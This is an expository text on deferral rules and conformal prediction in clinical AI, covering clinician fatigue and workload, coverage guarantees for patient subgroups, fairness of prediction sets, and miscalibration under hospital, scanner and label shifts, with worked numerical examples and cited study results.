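A hand-over rule reflects the strengths of the people in its training data. In the X-ray study, the ten radiologists had read different films, so a separate rule for each would have had very little data. Sun and colleagues instead combined the readings into one artificial reader. The radiologist on duty may be better or worse than that reader and have different weaknesses.

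The same person's performance can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a deferral rule that accounts for the time and the expert's recent record. In a simulation of chest X-ray reading over a working week, it raised the average AUROC to 0.836, from 0.792 for a fixed rule. They had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so the benefit in a real department would probably be smaller. When they replayed the real answers of three people labelling everyday photographs, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, and the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

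Such a rule collects data on the clinician's errors only from the cases it hands over. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it collects no new data to show that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to find out. They also point out that an employer could use the records to monitor individual staff.

Which cases a system should hand over depends on who receives them, even when the recipient is another model. The rule in *L2D-Clinical* (2026) passes clinical texts to a large language model instead of a person. The paper tested the rule only with models from the GPT-5 family, and the right cases to hand over might differ for a family with different strengths.

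A good rule can also become unworkable when the workload rises. If a clinic has 200 cases a day and hands over 30% of them, a clinician who can review 60 a day will just keep up. If a winter surge brings 300 cases a day, the same rule hands over 90, and the backlog grows by 30 a day. The time penalty t was set for a clinic without a queue, and it should now be higher because every hand-over delays other patients. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses this congestion problem. The clinician's accuracy may also change, because of the pressure and because a system that keeps the easy cases hands over a harder mix.

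A guarantee on the model's own answers can still hold if the rule for handing cases over stays fixed, but it doesn't cover the patients whose cases are handed over. Suppose a system answers 700 of 1,000 cases with a 2% error rate, and clinicians get 15% of the other 300 wrong. The model makes 14 errors and the clinicians make 45. If fatigue raises the clinicians' error rate to 25%, they make 75 errors, while the model's error rate stays at 2%.

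An adaptive rule would respond by having the model answer more cases. Suppose the model answers another 100 and gets 20 wrong, where the tired clinicians would have got 25 wrong. This prevents 5 errors overall, but it can still break the guarantee, because the model has now made 34 errors in 800 answers, or 4.25%, more than twice its earlier rate.

One way around the conflict is to let the system answer alone only when a case passes a fixed threshold, calibrated on fresh cases, and to use the adaptive rule only to decide who takes the other cases and in what order. When clinicians are overloaded, patients whose cases did not pass would wait longer, but the system would not start answering cases that the guarantee does not cover.

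## Guarantees on average and guarantees for each group of patients

Suppose nine tenths of a hospital's patients belong to one group and one tenth to another, and its prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 92% of the larger group and 72% of the smaller one. Average coverage is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%, so the hospital meets a 90% target. But the sets omit the right diagnosis for 28% of patients in the smaller group, compared with 8% in the larger one.

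The miss rate in a small group can be much higher than the overall rate. If a group makes up a share π of patients and the overall miss rate is alpha, the group's miss rate can be as high as alpha/π. With an overall miss rate of 10%, the rate can reach 20% in a group that makes up half of all patients and 100% in a group that makes up a tenth. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions hold 95% of the time overall but never for patients under 25.

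### Why no method can promise coverage for every patient

Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% for each possible patient record x:

P(right diagnosis on the list | record = x) ≥ 1 − alpha.

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that if patient records are so detailed that no two are identical, no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data.

1. Take a new patient's record, and consider only records that are almost identical to it. Make "almost identical" so strict that a calibration set would hardly ever include such a record.
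2. Imagine a second population that matches the real one, except that everyone with one of these records has a different disease, say sarcoidosis.
3. A calibration set from the second population would almost always look just like one from the real population. The method can't tell the two apart, so it must treat the new patient the same way in both.
4. In the second population, the guarantee requires the list to include sarcoidosis at least 90% of the time. The list must therefore include it about as often in the real population.
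5. The same reasoning applies to every other disease, so each one must be on the list about 90% of the time.

With 100 possible diagnoses, the average list would have about 90 entries. A method could meet the guarantee without using any information about the patient, by listing every diagnosis 90% of the time and none the other 10%. For a numerical prediction, such as a change in blood pressure, the interval would have infinite expected length.

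If similar patients have similar risks, a method can approach individual coverage as the data grow, but the promise then depends on that assumption.

Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker guarantee, that coverage holds in every group above a certain size. Suppose a hospital wants 95% coverage in any group that makes up at least 10% of its patients. It can set the overall error level at 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, because even if all the misses fell within one such group, they would affect at most 5% of its members. However, 99.5% overall coverage requires much longer lists. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do substantially better when records vary continuously, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible group of that size, including one made up of the patients the method serves worst.

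### A separate threshold for each group

A hospital can get a guarantee for each group of patients if it defines the groups in advance. For example, it can split its calibration cases by age band, find a threshold for each band by the usual rule, and apply that threshold to new patients in the same band. Researchers call this Mondrian conformal prediction. The rank argument then applies within each band, so the guarantee still holds if the bands' shares of the population change, provided that the distribution of cases within each band stays the same.

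Each group needs its own calibration cases. If 50 of the emergency department's 500 past patients were over 80, calibrating on those 50 would give that age group coverage between about 81% and 97% in 95% of calibrations, compared with 87% to 92.5% for the whole department.

Combining attributes makes the shortage worse. Six skin types, two sexes and four age bands make 48 groups, so 500 cases average about ten per group. At a 90% target, the method has to list every possible diagnosis for patients in any group with fewer than nine cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes the same problem for rare conditions and rare combinations of attributes.

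Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, tested separate thresholds for each group on forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. Their models predicted later brain and cognitive measurements from a first visit, with an interval around each prediction. For groups with too few cases, the researchers used the largest available score instead of an infinite threshold. This keeps the intervals finite but limits coverage to n/(n + 1) for a group with n cases, or 80% for a group with four. The table shows coverage at a 95% target for one of their two models in a cohort of 400 people.

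| Group | One shared threshold | Separate thresholds | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| More severe dementia | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| Aged 80 or over | 97.1% | 92.2% | 96.1% |
| Non-white | 100% | 82.7% | 97.5% |
| Male | 97.8% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

Using a separate threshold for each group, the standard remedy for unequal coverage, gave lower coverage in every row. Zhong and colleagues report that coverage for high-risk groups fell short of the target in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target across two cohorts. In their abstract, they attribute all 57 shortfalls to the shared threshold, but their detailed results don't support this. For the model and cohort above, coverage was more than a percentage point below the target in 6 of 18 combinations with the shared threshold and in 15 with separate thresholds.

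With the shared threshold, intervals covered 82.5% of visits by patients with severe dementia, below the 90% target. These patients' results are harder to predict, so the shared intervals are too narrow for them, and more data wouldn't fix that. Across both cohorts, coverage fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points for groups at high clinical risk but showed no average shortfall for demographic groups, so an audit of race and sex alone would have missed the patients with the worst coverage.

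The combined method pools more calibration cases and sets a separate threshold for each group, with the shared threshold as a minimum. It restored or nearly restored coverage, but the intervals for the first two groups in the table became about 1.6 times as wide as those from a pooled shared threshold. The figures for small groups are imprecise; the severe-dementia row, for example, is based on only 40 visits.

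### One calculation for overlapping groups

Using separate thresholds means placing each patient in one group, but a patient can be a woman, over 80 and in heart failure. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method that handles overlapping groups, and Cherian and colleagues later used it in claim filtering.

The method chooses the threshold by quantile regression, which minimizes a total penalty over the calibration scores. Each score above the threshold adds 1 − alpha times its distance from the threshold, and each score below adds alpha times its distance. At a 90% target, alpha is 0.1, so a score above the threshold adds nine times as much as one equally far below. The total is therefore smallest when about 90% of the scores are below the threshold, which is the threshold ordinary conformal prediction uses.

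Gibbs and colleagues replace the single threshold with a sum of adjustments, one for each group the patient belongs to:

threshold(x) = sum of β_G over all groups G that contain x.

The threshold for the patient above adds the adjustments for women, for people over 80 and for heart failure. To decide whether a diagnosis is included in her list, the method computes the diagnosis's score, adds her to the calibration data as if that diagnosis were right, and refits all the adjustments. The diagnosis is included if its score is no higher than her refitted threshold. Gibbs and colleagues found a shortcut that avoids refitting for every possible score.

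When the total loss is at its minimum, no small change to any adjustment can reduce it. Raising the adjustment for women by a small amount adds alpha times that amount to the loss for every woman whose score is below her threshold, and subtracts 1 − alpha times that amount for every woman whose score is above. These changes balance only when a share alpha of the women have scores above their thresholds, apart from scores exactly at the threshold. The new patient is one of these women and exchangeable with the others, so the list includes her true diagnosis with probability at least 1 − alpha. The same argument applies to every other group she belongs to.

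If the scores have no ties, coverage in each group G also has an upper limit:

1 − alpha ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − alpha + (number of groups)/((n + 1) × share of patients in G).

With ten groups and 5,000 calibration cases, coverage for a group that makes up a tenth of patients is between 90% and 92%. With 500 cases, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the theorem no longer rules out lists that contain every possible answer. As in ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so coverage at one hospital can fall below 90%.

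In simulations, Gibbs and colleagues' method kept coverage close to the target, while ordinary quantile regression, which leaves out the new case, fell noticeably short. But stronger guarantees can require longer lists. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) applied the method and found its sets "significantly larger than optimal", which it attributed partly to the stronger guarantee.

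### Small intersections and groups nobody named

Guaranteeing coverage for women and for older patients doesn't guarantee it for older women. Suppose four groups are equally large, with coverage of 98% for younger women, 82% for older women, 82% for younger men and 98% for older men. Coverage is then 90% for women, for men, for younger patients and for older patients. A 90% guarantee holds for each of these, but the list omits the right diagnosis for 18% of older women and 18% of younger men.

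A hospital can name these intersections as groups too, but their number grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 full combinations, most of which would have few or no calibration cases.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, try to narrow such gaps while keeping the guarantee for the larger groups. Someone must first name the subdivisions, such as occupations. Within each one, their method raises the nonconformity scores of the better-covered group and lowers those of the other, which shifts coverage towards the patients who had less of it. They also derive a limit on how far any method can narrow these gaps while keeping coverage equal between the larger groups.

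Other methods look for poorly covered patients without using group labels. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) reports better coverage across skin types in clinical photographs, without access to skin type. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) has the same aim for hospital records, where it found that standard conformal prediction met its overall target but covered several clinically important groups less well. These methods can improve coverage for groups that nobody specified, but because of the impossibility result they cannot guarantee it for every such group.

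### Coverage by specialty, skin type and age

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) measured language models' coverage by medical specialty. The researchers drew 20 answers per question from three open models, each with 70 billion parameters, and aimed for 90% coverage overall. Each specialty had about 145 exam questions with four options each. The brackets in the table show the average number of options listed.

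| Specialty | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 83.4% (1.06) | 94.5% (1.21) | 92.4% (1.43) |
| Gastroenterology | 83.4% (1.11) | 91.0% (1.14) | 89.0% (1.38) |
| Infectious diseases | 83.3% (1.08) | 92.4% (1.16) | 86.2% (1.40) |
| Neurology | 85.4% (1.10) | 95.2% (1.21) | 91.0% (1.43) |
| Obstetrics and gynecology | 89.7% (1.10) | 93.1% (1.16) | 89.7% (1.32) |
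| Pediatrics | 87.6% (1.04) | 96.5% (1.21) | 92.4% (1.42) |
| All six | 85.5% (1.08) | 93.8% (1.18) | 90.1% (1.40) |

The differences between specialties are less informative than they look because each specialty has only 145 questions. A specialty with true coverage of 90% could easily have measured coverage anywhere from 85% to 95%, and all of OpenBioLLM's results are in that range. Llama's overall shortfall is too large to be due to chance. Testoni and Calixto attribute it to overconfidence and poor generalization from the calibration questions. The sampling may also have contributed, because a list can't include an option that the model never gave in 20 attempts.

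The same benchmark shows much larger differences in accuracy. On speech and language pathology, all ten open models got between 27% and 35% of questions right, little better than guessing. The three models above got at least 85% right in clinical psychology. Testoni and Calixto left the rarer specialties out of the conformal test because those specialties had too few questions. A failure in one of them could easily go unnoticed in an overall figure.

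In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021), Lu, Lemay and colleagues used 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions and set a separate threshold for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). Malignant conditions made up 15.4% of type 1 images but 9.6% of type 6 images, so a shared threshold would be based on a mix of diseases that matched neither group. Age can matter too. In *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026), coverage on images of skin lesions was slightly lower for patients over 60 than for younger ones.

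### When abstaining hurts the group with the most errors

Averages can also mislead when a system answers only its most confident cases. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets, including chest X-rays that models checked for fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need treatment.

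In an invented example, a model reads 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them from patients with untreated fluid. It gets 50 of those 100 right and 855 of the other 900, for an accuracy of 90.5%. The hospital then lets it answer only when it is confident. It answers 600 of the other cases and gets 594 right, but answers 40 of the untreated cases and gets only 15 right. Overall accuracy on the answered cases rises to 95.2%, while accuracy for untreated patients falls from 50% to 37.5%. Because untreated patients have no chest tube, the model is confident that they are healthy, so its wrong answers about them can still pass the threshold.

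In the experiments, average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. Accuracy for the worst-served group fell steadily on the dataset about hair colour in photographs. It both rose and fell on three others, including the X-rays. On the fifth, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 65% to 75% when the models answered half of the cases, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

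Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. If a group's margins form a symmetric bell-shaped curve centred above zero, abstaining removes a larger share of the errors than of the right answers. If the curve is centred below zero, the model gets most of the group's cases wrong, and its most confident answers are wrong even more often.

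When Jones and colleagues trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, abstaining helped every group. This training requires group labels and a model the hospital can retrain, which rules out closed frontier models. Separate thresholds don't fully solve the problem either. The hospital can see whether a patient has a tube, but it can't set a separate threshold for patients with untreated fluid because it doesn't yet know who has fluid. It can still test its rule on past patients who turned out to have untreated fluid. These experiments used small models from 2020 or earlier, so they show how the problem arises but not how common it is in current systems.

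### Equal coverage or equally useful lists

Lu and colleagues favour equal coverage as a standard of fairness in medicine. Disease rates differ between groups, so requiring a model to make the same predictions for every group could mislead clinicians. Equal coverage allows the predictions to differ but holds each group's miss rate to the same limit. For a fixed model and score, however, the only way to raise coverage for a harder group is to lengthen its lists.

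In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects people who use the lists. They recruited 600 online participants for three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photograph, naming an occupation from a short biography, and recognizing an emotion in a recording. Some participants worked without help, while others saw lists from a shared threshold, from separate thresholds for each group, or from a third, non-conformal method. The researchers defined the groups by age for photographs and by gender for the other two tasks. Each cell below gives the result for a shared threshold, then for separate ones.

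| Task | Largest coverage gap between groups | Largest gap in average list length | Ratio of greatest to smallest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.4 → 2.6 points | 0.75 → 3.16 | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Biographies | 2.7 → 0.0 points | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Recordings | 3.9 → 0.6 points | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |

The last column measures benefit by how much the lists improved participants' odds of a right answer over working without help. A ratio of 1 means the lists helped every group equally. In all three tasks, separate thresholds made coverage more equal across groups but the benefit less equal. Participants did slightly worse on photographs of older people with these lists than without any, though that difference could be due to chance. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equal list lengths across groups, or an equal share of one-answer lists.

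In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison by having language models make the choices instead of people. In four tasks, methods with more equal list lengths generally produced more equal benefits, while methods with more equal coverage generally produced less equal benefits. They suggest separate thresholds for clusters of similarly difficult answers, which in a hospital would be clusters of diagnoses instead of groups of patients. The study gives only limited support to the earlier findings, because Cresswell is also an author and the simulated choices matched the human results only roughly. For biographies, separate thresholds for each group raised the inequality from 12% to 33% when people made the choices, but only from 6.9% to 8.1% when language models did.

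These results may not apply to clinics, because the participants weren't clinicians and had to pick one answer without gathering more information. A doctor with a longer list can order a test that narrows it. Making the lists equally long also has a drawback, because lists of two diagnoses for everyone might contain the right one for 94% of one group and 80% of another. If the missing diagnosis is a cancer, a longer list would probably have been better.

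Average list length can also be misleading. Suppose a hospital has two clinics, and women's lists are 10% longer than men's in both. Women's lists average 2.2 entries in dermatology and 5.5 in neurology, while men's average 2.0 and 5.0. If 80% of the women but only 20% of the men attend dermatology, women's lists average 2.86 entries overall and men's average 4.4. The hospital would conclude that women get shorter lists, though they get longer ones in each clinic. Gao and colleagues compare groups after reweighting them to a similar mix of cases, which can expose such reversals.

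If a clinic defers to the model, nobody reads the lists, and the dispute is then about which patients get an answer. To hold the error rate among answered cases to 2% in every group, the model might have to answer 70% of cases in one group and 40% in another. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (*Unequal Uncertainty*, 2026) argue that withholding uncertain predictions can amount to unlawful discrimination under UK equality law, because some groups would more often get an unaided human decision. They consider it legally safer to show every prediction and flag the doubtful ones.

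Their cases were consumer credit and the risk of reoffending, where neither the model nor the human decision-maker can observe the outcome in advance. A clinician can often examine the patient or order a test, so handing a case over may lead to a better decision. And if a person has to look at every prediction, flagged or not, the clinic isn't deferring to the model. A separate error limit for each group therefore seems the better starting point for unchecked use. Patients in a group with a low answer rate may wait longer, but a clinician sees their cases, whereas no one would check the extra errors in a group with a high error rate.

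A more accurate model can reduce differences between groups in both coverage and list length. In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, a system called TRUECAM classified lung cancers from microscope slides. Changes to the model and to the selection of image regions raised overall accuracy and cut the accuracy gap between racial groups by 38% in one dataset and 78% in another. When a model is about equally accurate and confident in every group, one shared threshold gives every group similar coverage and list lengths.

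## Hospitals and patients that differ from the calibration data

A threshold's stated error rate holds only while new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. A hospital can break this condition by using another hospital's threshold, keeping its own for too long, or counting many samples from one patient as separate cases.

### Four ways to lose exchangeability

A new hospital may have a different mix of patients. Suppose a model's lists contain the right diagnosis for 95% of patients under 70 and 80% of older ones. At a hospital where two thirds of the patients are under 70, coverage is 90%. At another where only one third are, the same threshold gives 85%. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the probability of each disease, given a patient's record, is the same at both hospitals.

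Diseases can also become more or less common, which is called label shift. Suppose the lists contain the right diagnosis for 52% of patients with flu and 92% of other patients. In spring, when 5% of patients have flu, coverage is 90%. In a winter when 30% have it, coverage falls to 80%, even though flu's symptoms haven't changed. Label shift also changes how likely a diagnosis is for the same record, so a fever and cough point more strongly to flu in January than in May.

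Practice and definitions can change while the patients stay the same. If a hospital lowers its cut-off for diagnosing high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, a patient with a reading of 135/85 is labelled healthy in the calibration set but would now be diagnosed with high blood pressure. Similarly, when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, patients with the same symptoms need a different prescription.

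Finally, many calibration cases may come from the same patient. Fifty notes about one person share a medical history and perhaps a copied mistake, so they are much less informative than notes about fifty people. They also aren't exchangeable with a note about someone new, because a reader could pick out the new note even after all the notes were shuffled.

### Giving some past cases more weight

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) correct for a different mix of patients by counting some calibration cases more than others. Each record x gets a weight w(x), which is how common such records are among the new patients divided by how common they are among the calibration patients.

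Ordinary conformal prediction gives each of the n calibration scores an equal share, 1/(n + 1), and reserves one share for the new patient. The weighted version gives calibration case i the share

p_i = w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)),

where x is the new patient's record. The new patient's own share is w(x) divided by the same total, and the method treats the unknown score as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares of all scores up to that point add up to at least 1 − alpha.

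For example, suppose there are nine past patients and the target is 80%. Six are under 70 and have scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. The other three are 70 or over and have scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. The ordinary rule sets the threshold at the eighth score, 0.60. At the new hospital, two thirds of the patients are 70 or over instead of one third, so each older patient gets a weight of 2 and each younger one a weight of 1/2. The nine weights add up to 9, and a new patient aged 75 brings the total to 11. Scores up to 0.60 have 7/11 of the total weight, or 64%, and scores up to 0.80 have 9/11, or 82%. The threshold therefore rises to 0.80, which makes the lists longer.

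Because 82% is below the 90% target, this patient's list must include every diagnosis. The ordinary rule would have used a threshold of 0.80. Weighting effectively shrinks the calibration set, because a few cases count for most of the total. A common estimate of the effective size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 81/13.5, so the nine cases count as about six equally weighted cases.

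The weighted lists have the full coverage guarantee under two conditions. First, the relationship between a patient's record and the right answer must be the same for the old and new patients, which rules out changed definitions and most changes in disease frequency. Second, the hospital must know the weights. These exist only if the calibration set comes from a population that includes every kind of patient the new hospital treats, so a calibration set of adults can't be weighted to represent a children's ward.

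A hospital doesn't know the weights, but it can estimate them without any diagnoses by training a classifier to tell the new hospital's records from the old ones. If the classifier gives a record a probability p of coming from the new hospital, the record's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p).

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. With a 90% target, a shift they created cut coverage to 82.2%. The true weights raised it to 90.8%, and weights estimated with either of two classifiers raised it to 91.0%. But each measurement had only five features. A medical record has far more, which makes it easier to tell two hospitals apart and produces more extreme weights. A record with a p of 0.99 gets 99 times the weight of one with a p of 0.50.

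When disease frequencies change, the weights can depend on the disease instead of the record, a method Angelopoulos and colleagues credit to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021). It assumes that each disease still looks the same in patients' records, and it requires the new frequencies. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025) suggest a separate threshold for each disease, which doesn't require the new frequencies. This is Mondrian conformal prediction with diseases as the groups, so even rare diseases need enough calibration cases of their own.

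### Moving models between intensive-care units

In *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, Tuwani and Beam (2023) tested weighting on 2014 and 2015 records from US intensive-care units. They trained simple models at one hospital and used them at another, with a 90% coverage target and no diagnoses or outcomes from the second hospital. The models predicted whether a patient would die, which of eight conditions the patient had, and how many more days the patient would stay. Each table cell gives the result without weights, then with them.

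| Prediction | Evaluations that missed the target | Average size of the prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 63% → 5% | 1.31 → 1.64 outcomes |
| Conditions | 78% → 27% | 4.85 → 6.81 |
| Remaining stay | 60% → 10% | 7.9 → 34.0 days |

The first column may overstate the harm done by the shift, because nearly half of all calibrations give coverage below the target even without a shift. The worst cases are clearer evidence of harm. Without weights, coverage for deaths and remaining length of stay was up to 30 percentage points below the target.

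The second column shows how large the prediction sets and intervals became after the correction. A patient either survives or dies, so an average set size of 1.64 means that at least 64% of the sets contained both outcomes. An interval of 34 days for the rest of an intensive-care stay is hardly more useful. The weights were probably extreme, since a classifier could tell the hospitals' patients apart with an average AUROC of 0.94. Weighting restored most of the coverage, but it left few predictions that a clinic could act on without checking them.

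Tuwani and Beam suspect that results were poorer for the eight conditions because of label shift or a change in how records relate to answers. Weighting by record does not correct for either of these.

### A limit on lost coverage that a hospital cannot calculate

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, need neither condition, but they offer a weaker promise. The hospital chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, for instance giving older cases less. The new case has a weight of 1. If the cases are independent, then

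lost coverage ≤ 2 × (w_1 d_1 + … + w_n d_n) / (1 + w_1 + … + w_n).

Here d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution that produced calibration case i and the one that produces the new case. It is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose a hospital has 250 cases from this year at a distance of 0.02 and 250 older ones at a distance of 0.10. With equal weights, coverage could fall short by up to 12 percentage points. Giving the older cases a weight of 0.1 would lower the maximum shortfall to 5.4 points. Ignoring them would lower it to 4 points but halve the calibration set.

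The hospital can't calculate these distances from patient records alone, because they also depend on the correct diagnoses. Barber and colleagues also give a tighter bound that uses only the nonconformity scores, so changes that don't affect the scores don't affect the bound. But calculating the score of a new patient's correct diagnosis still requires knowing that diagnosis. A hospital with enough new diagnoses to estimate the distances could use those diagnoses to recalibrate instead.

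The bound supports giving more weight to recent and local cases. If nothing has changed, weights chosen in advance leave the original guarantee intact. But a hospital can't use the bound to display a coverage figure, or even to predict whether coverage will be below or above the target. If the new patients are easier to diagnose, coverage will exceed the target and the lists will be longer than necessary.

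### Adapting to new questions for a language model

Weighting is especially difficult for language models because almost every prompt is unique. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) presented a practical four-step version at the machine-learning conference ICML, in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*.

1. Embed the prompts. A small language model turns each calibration question, and each of a batch of new questions, into a list of 384 numbers. Questions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
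2. Estimate the weights. A classifier learns to tell the new questions from the old ones, and its probabilities give a weight for each calibration question.
3. Regularize. The method replaces the new question's own weight with the largest weight of any calibration question.
4. Set one threshold for the whole batch from the weighted scores.

The third step prevents one unusual question from making the list include everything. If the new patient in the earlier example had a weight of 20, the nine past patients would make up only 9/29 of the total weight, or 31%, and no finite threshold could reach 80%. With the weight cut to 2, the threshold is 0.80, but the full guarantee no longer holds, even with perfect weights. Lin and colleagues prove a bound similar to the one by Barber and colleagues, and both contain distances that a hospital can't measure without new correct answers.

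The experiments used a six-option version of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with 16 open models and a 90% coverage target. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and several models fell short on more than half of their pairs. The new method raised every model's median coverage and made severe shortfalls much rarer, though it did not eliminate them. It helped most where ordinary coverage was worst, and it made the answer lists only modestly longer.

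The test does not closely resemble clinical use. The models include Llama 2 and Falcon, which are several generations old. Lin and colleagues note that they tested only multiple-choice questions and that free text would need new scores. Their method also needs a batch of new prompts in advance and depends on the quality of the embedding. It works best when prompts with similar embeddings are about equally hard for the model. Two clinical notes that differ only in a potassium level may have nearly identical embeddings, even though one describes a routine case and the other an emergency.

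Changing the exam subject also leaves the answer key valid, so the experiment tests a change in the questions but not in which answers count as correct.

### New scanners, rare tissue and other clinics

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) studied a system that looks for prostate cancer in tissue samples. With the error level set at 0.1%, the system made one error on 794 samples from the laboratory and scanners used in training, and flagged 22% of the samples for a pathologist. Without conformal prediction, it made 14 errors.

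They then trained a version on images from one brand of scanner and tested it on 449 slides scanned with another. The error rate exceeded the chosen level at every setting. The guarantee held on those slides when training and testing used the same brand, so the change of scanner caused the failure. The guarantee also failed on slides from two outside laboratories. In one of these sets, different pathologists had also graded the samples, so the laboratory, the scanner and the grading standard all changed together.

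A statistical test needed only 49 samples to detect the change for the new scanner, and 10 and 12 for the outside laboratories. A hospital could run such a test before using the system on patients, even if a pathologist had to grade every sample.

Olsson and colleagues also tested the system on 179 samples of rare tissue types that had seldom or never appeared in its training data. Conformal prediction cut the errors from 44 to 3, mostly by flagging 143 samples for a pathologist. Three errors in 179 is still about 17 times the 0.1% error level. The system gave a single answer for only 36 samples, so 8% of the answers a clinic might have acted on were wrong. One error was a missed cancer, and the other two involved Cowper's glands, normal structures that can resemble cancer.

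More recent studies have found similar failures. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, calibrated systems that grade diabetic eye disease on photographs from one Indian hospital and tested them on photographs from another clinic. The camera changed, and the share of severe cases rose from about 5% to 18%. Neither weighting method fits this combination, because weighting by record assumes that the link from image to grade is fixed, and weighting by disease assumes that each grade looks the same at both sites. With a 95% target, one system's lists included the right grade for only 75% of severe cases. Restricting the lists to neighbouring grades raised this to 94.5% and barely lengthened them. But on a third collection of images, another model's restricted lists included the right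 grade for only 74.1% of all images.

Weighting can also make no difference. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, which sorts pancreatic cancers into two subtypes, coverage on patients from another study was 84.7% both with and without weights, against a target of 95%. Nearly every list contained only one subtype. Reaching 95% would have required many more lists containing both, but this could not be seen from the calibration scores.

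Calibrating on labelled data from the new site works much better. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports 90.2% coverage at a 90% target after recalibration on 1,000 labelled images from an outside collection. In *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, calibrating on a tenth of a new site's images raised one model's coverage there from 75.4% to 95.4%, but the share of lists with a single answer fell from 94.8% to 20.7%. Local calibration restored the guarantee and showed that the model was too uncertain at that site to be used unchecked for most patients.

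### Thousands of cells from thirty slides

A calibration set can also contain far fewer independent examples than its size suggests. *PathoSafe* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a malaria detector that examines single blood cells. Its calibration set had 3,605 cells, but they came from only 30 slides. Cells on the same slide share its staining and lighting, so one badly stained slide can cause dozens of errors at once.

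He and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence upper limit on the detector's error rate for deliberately degraded images. They did this once as if every cell were independent and once counting each slide as a single observation. They then divided the slides between calibration and testing in 200 different ways.

| Unit counted | Upper limit on the error rate | Divisions in which the limit held |
|---|---|---|
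| Cell | 5.4% | 40 of 200 |
| Slide | 25.2% | 200 of 200 |

A limit that should have held at least 95% of the time held only 20% of the time. The exact figure might differ elsewhere, because all 200 divisions reuse the same small pool of slides.

The choice of unit also reversed the conclusion. The experiment was meant to show that restoring degraded images before analysis reduced errors, so the limit had to be below 23.9%, the error rate without restoration. The cell-based limit passed easily, but the slide-based one failed. He and colleagues estimate that 38 independent slides would have been enough.

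A standard formula shows how quickly repeated cases lose their value. If n cases come in clusters of average size m, and ρ is the correlation between cases in a cluster, the effective number of cases is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With about 120 cells per slide and a correlation of just 0.1 between results on the same slide, the 3,605 cells would provide about as much information as 280 independent ones. If the cells on each slide always succeeded or failed together, they would provide as much information as 30 independent cells.

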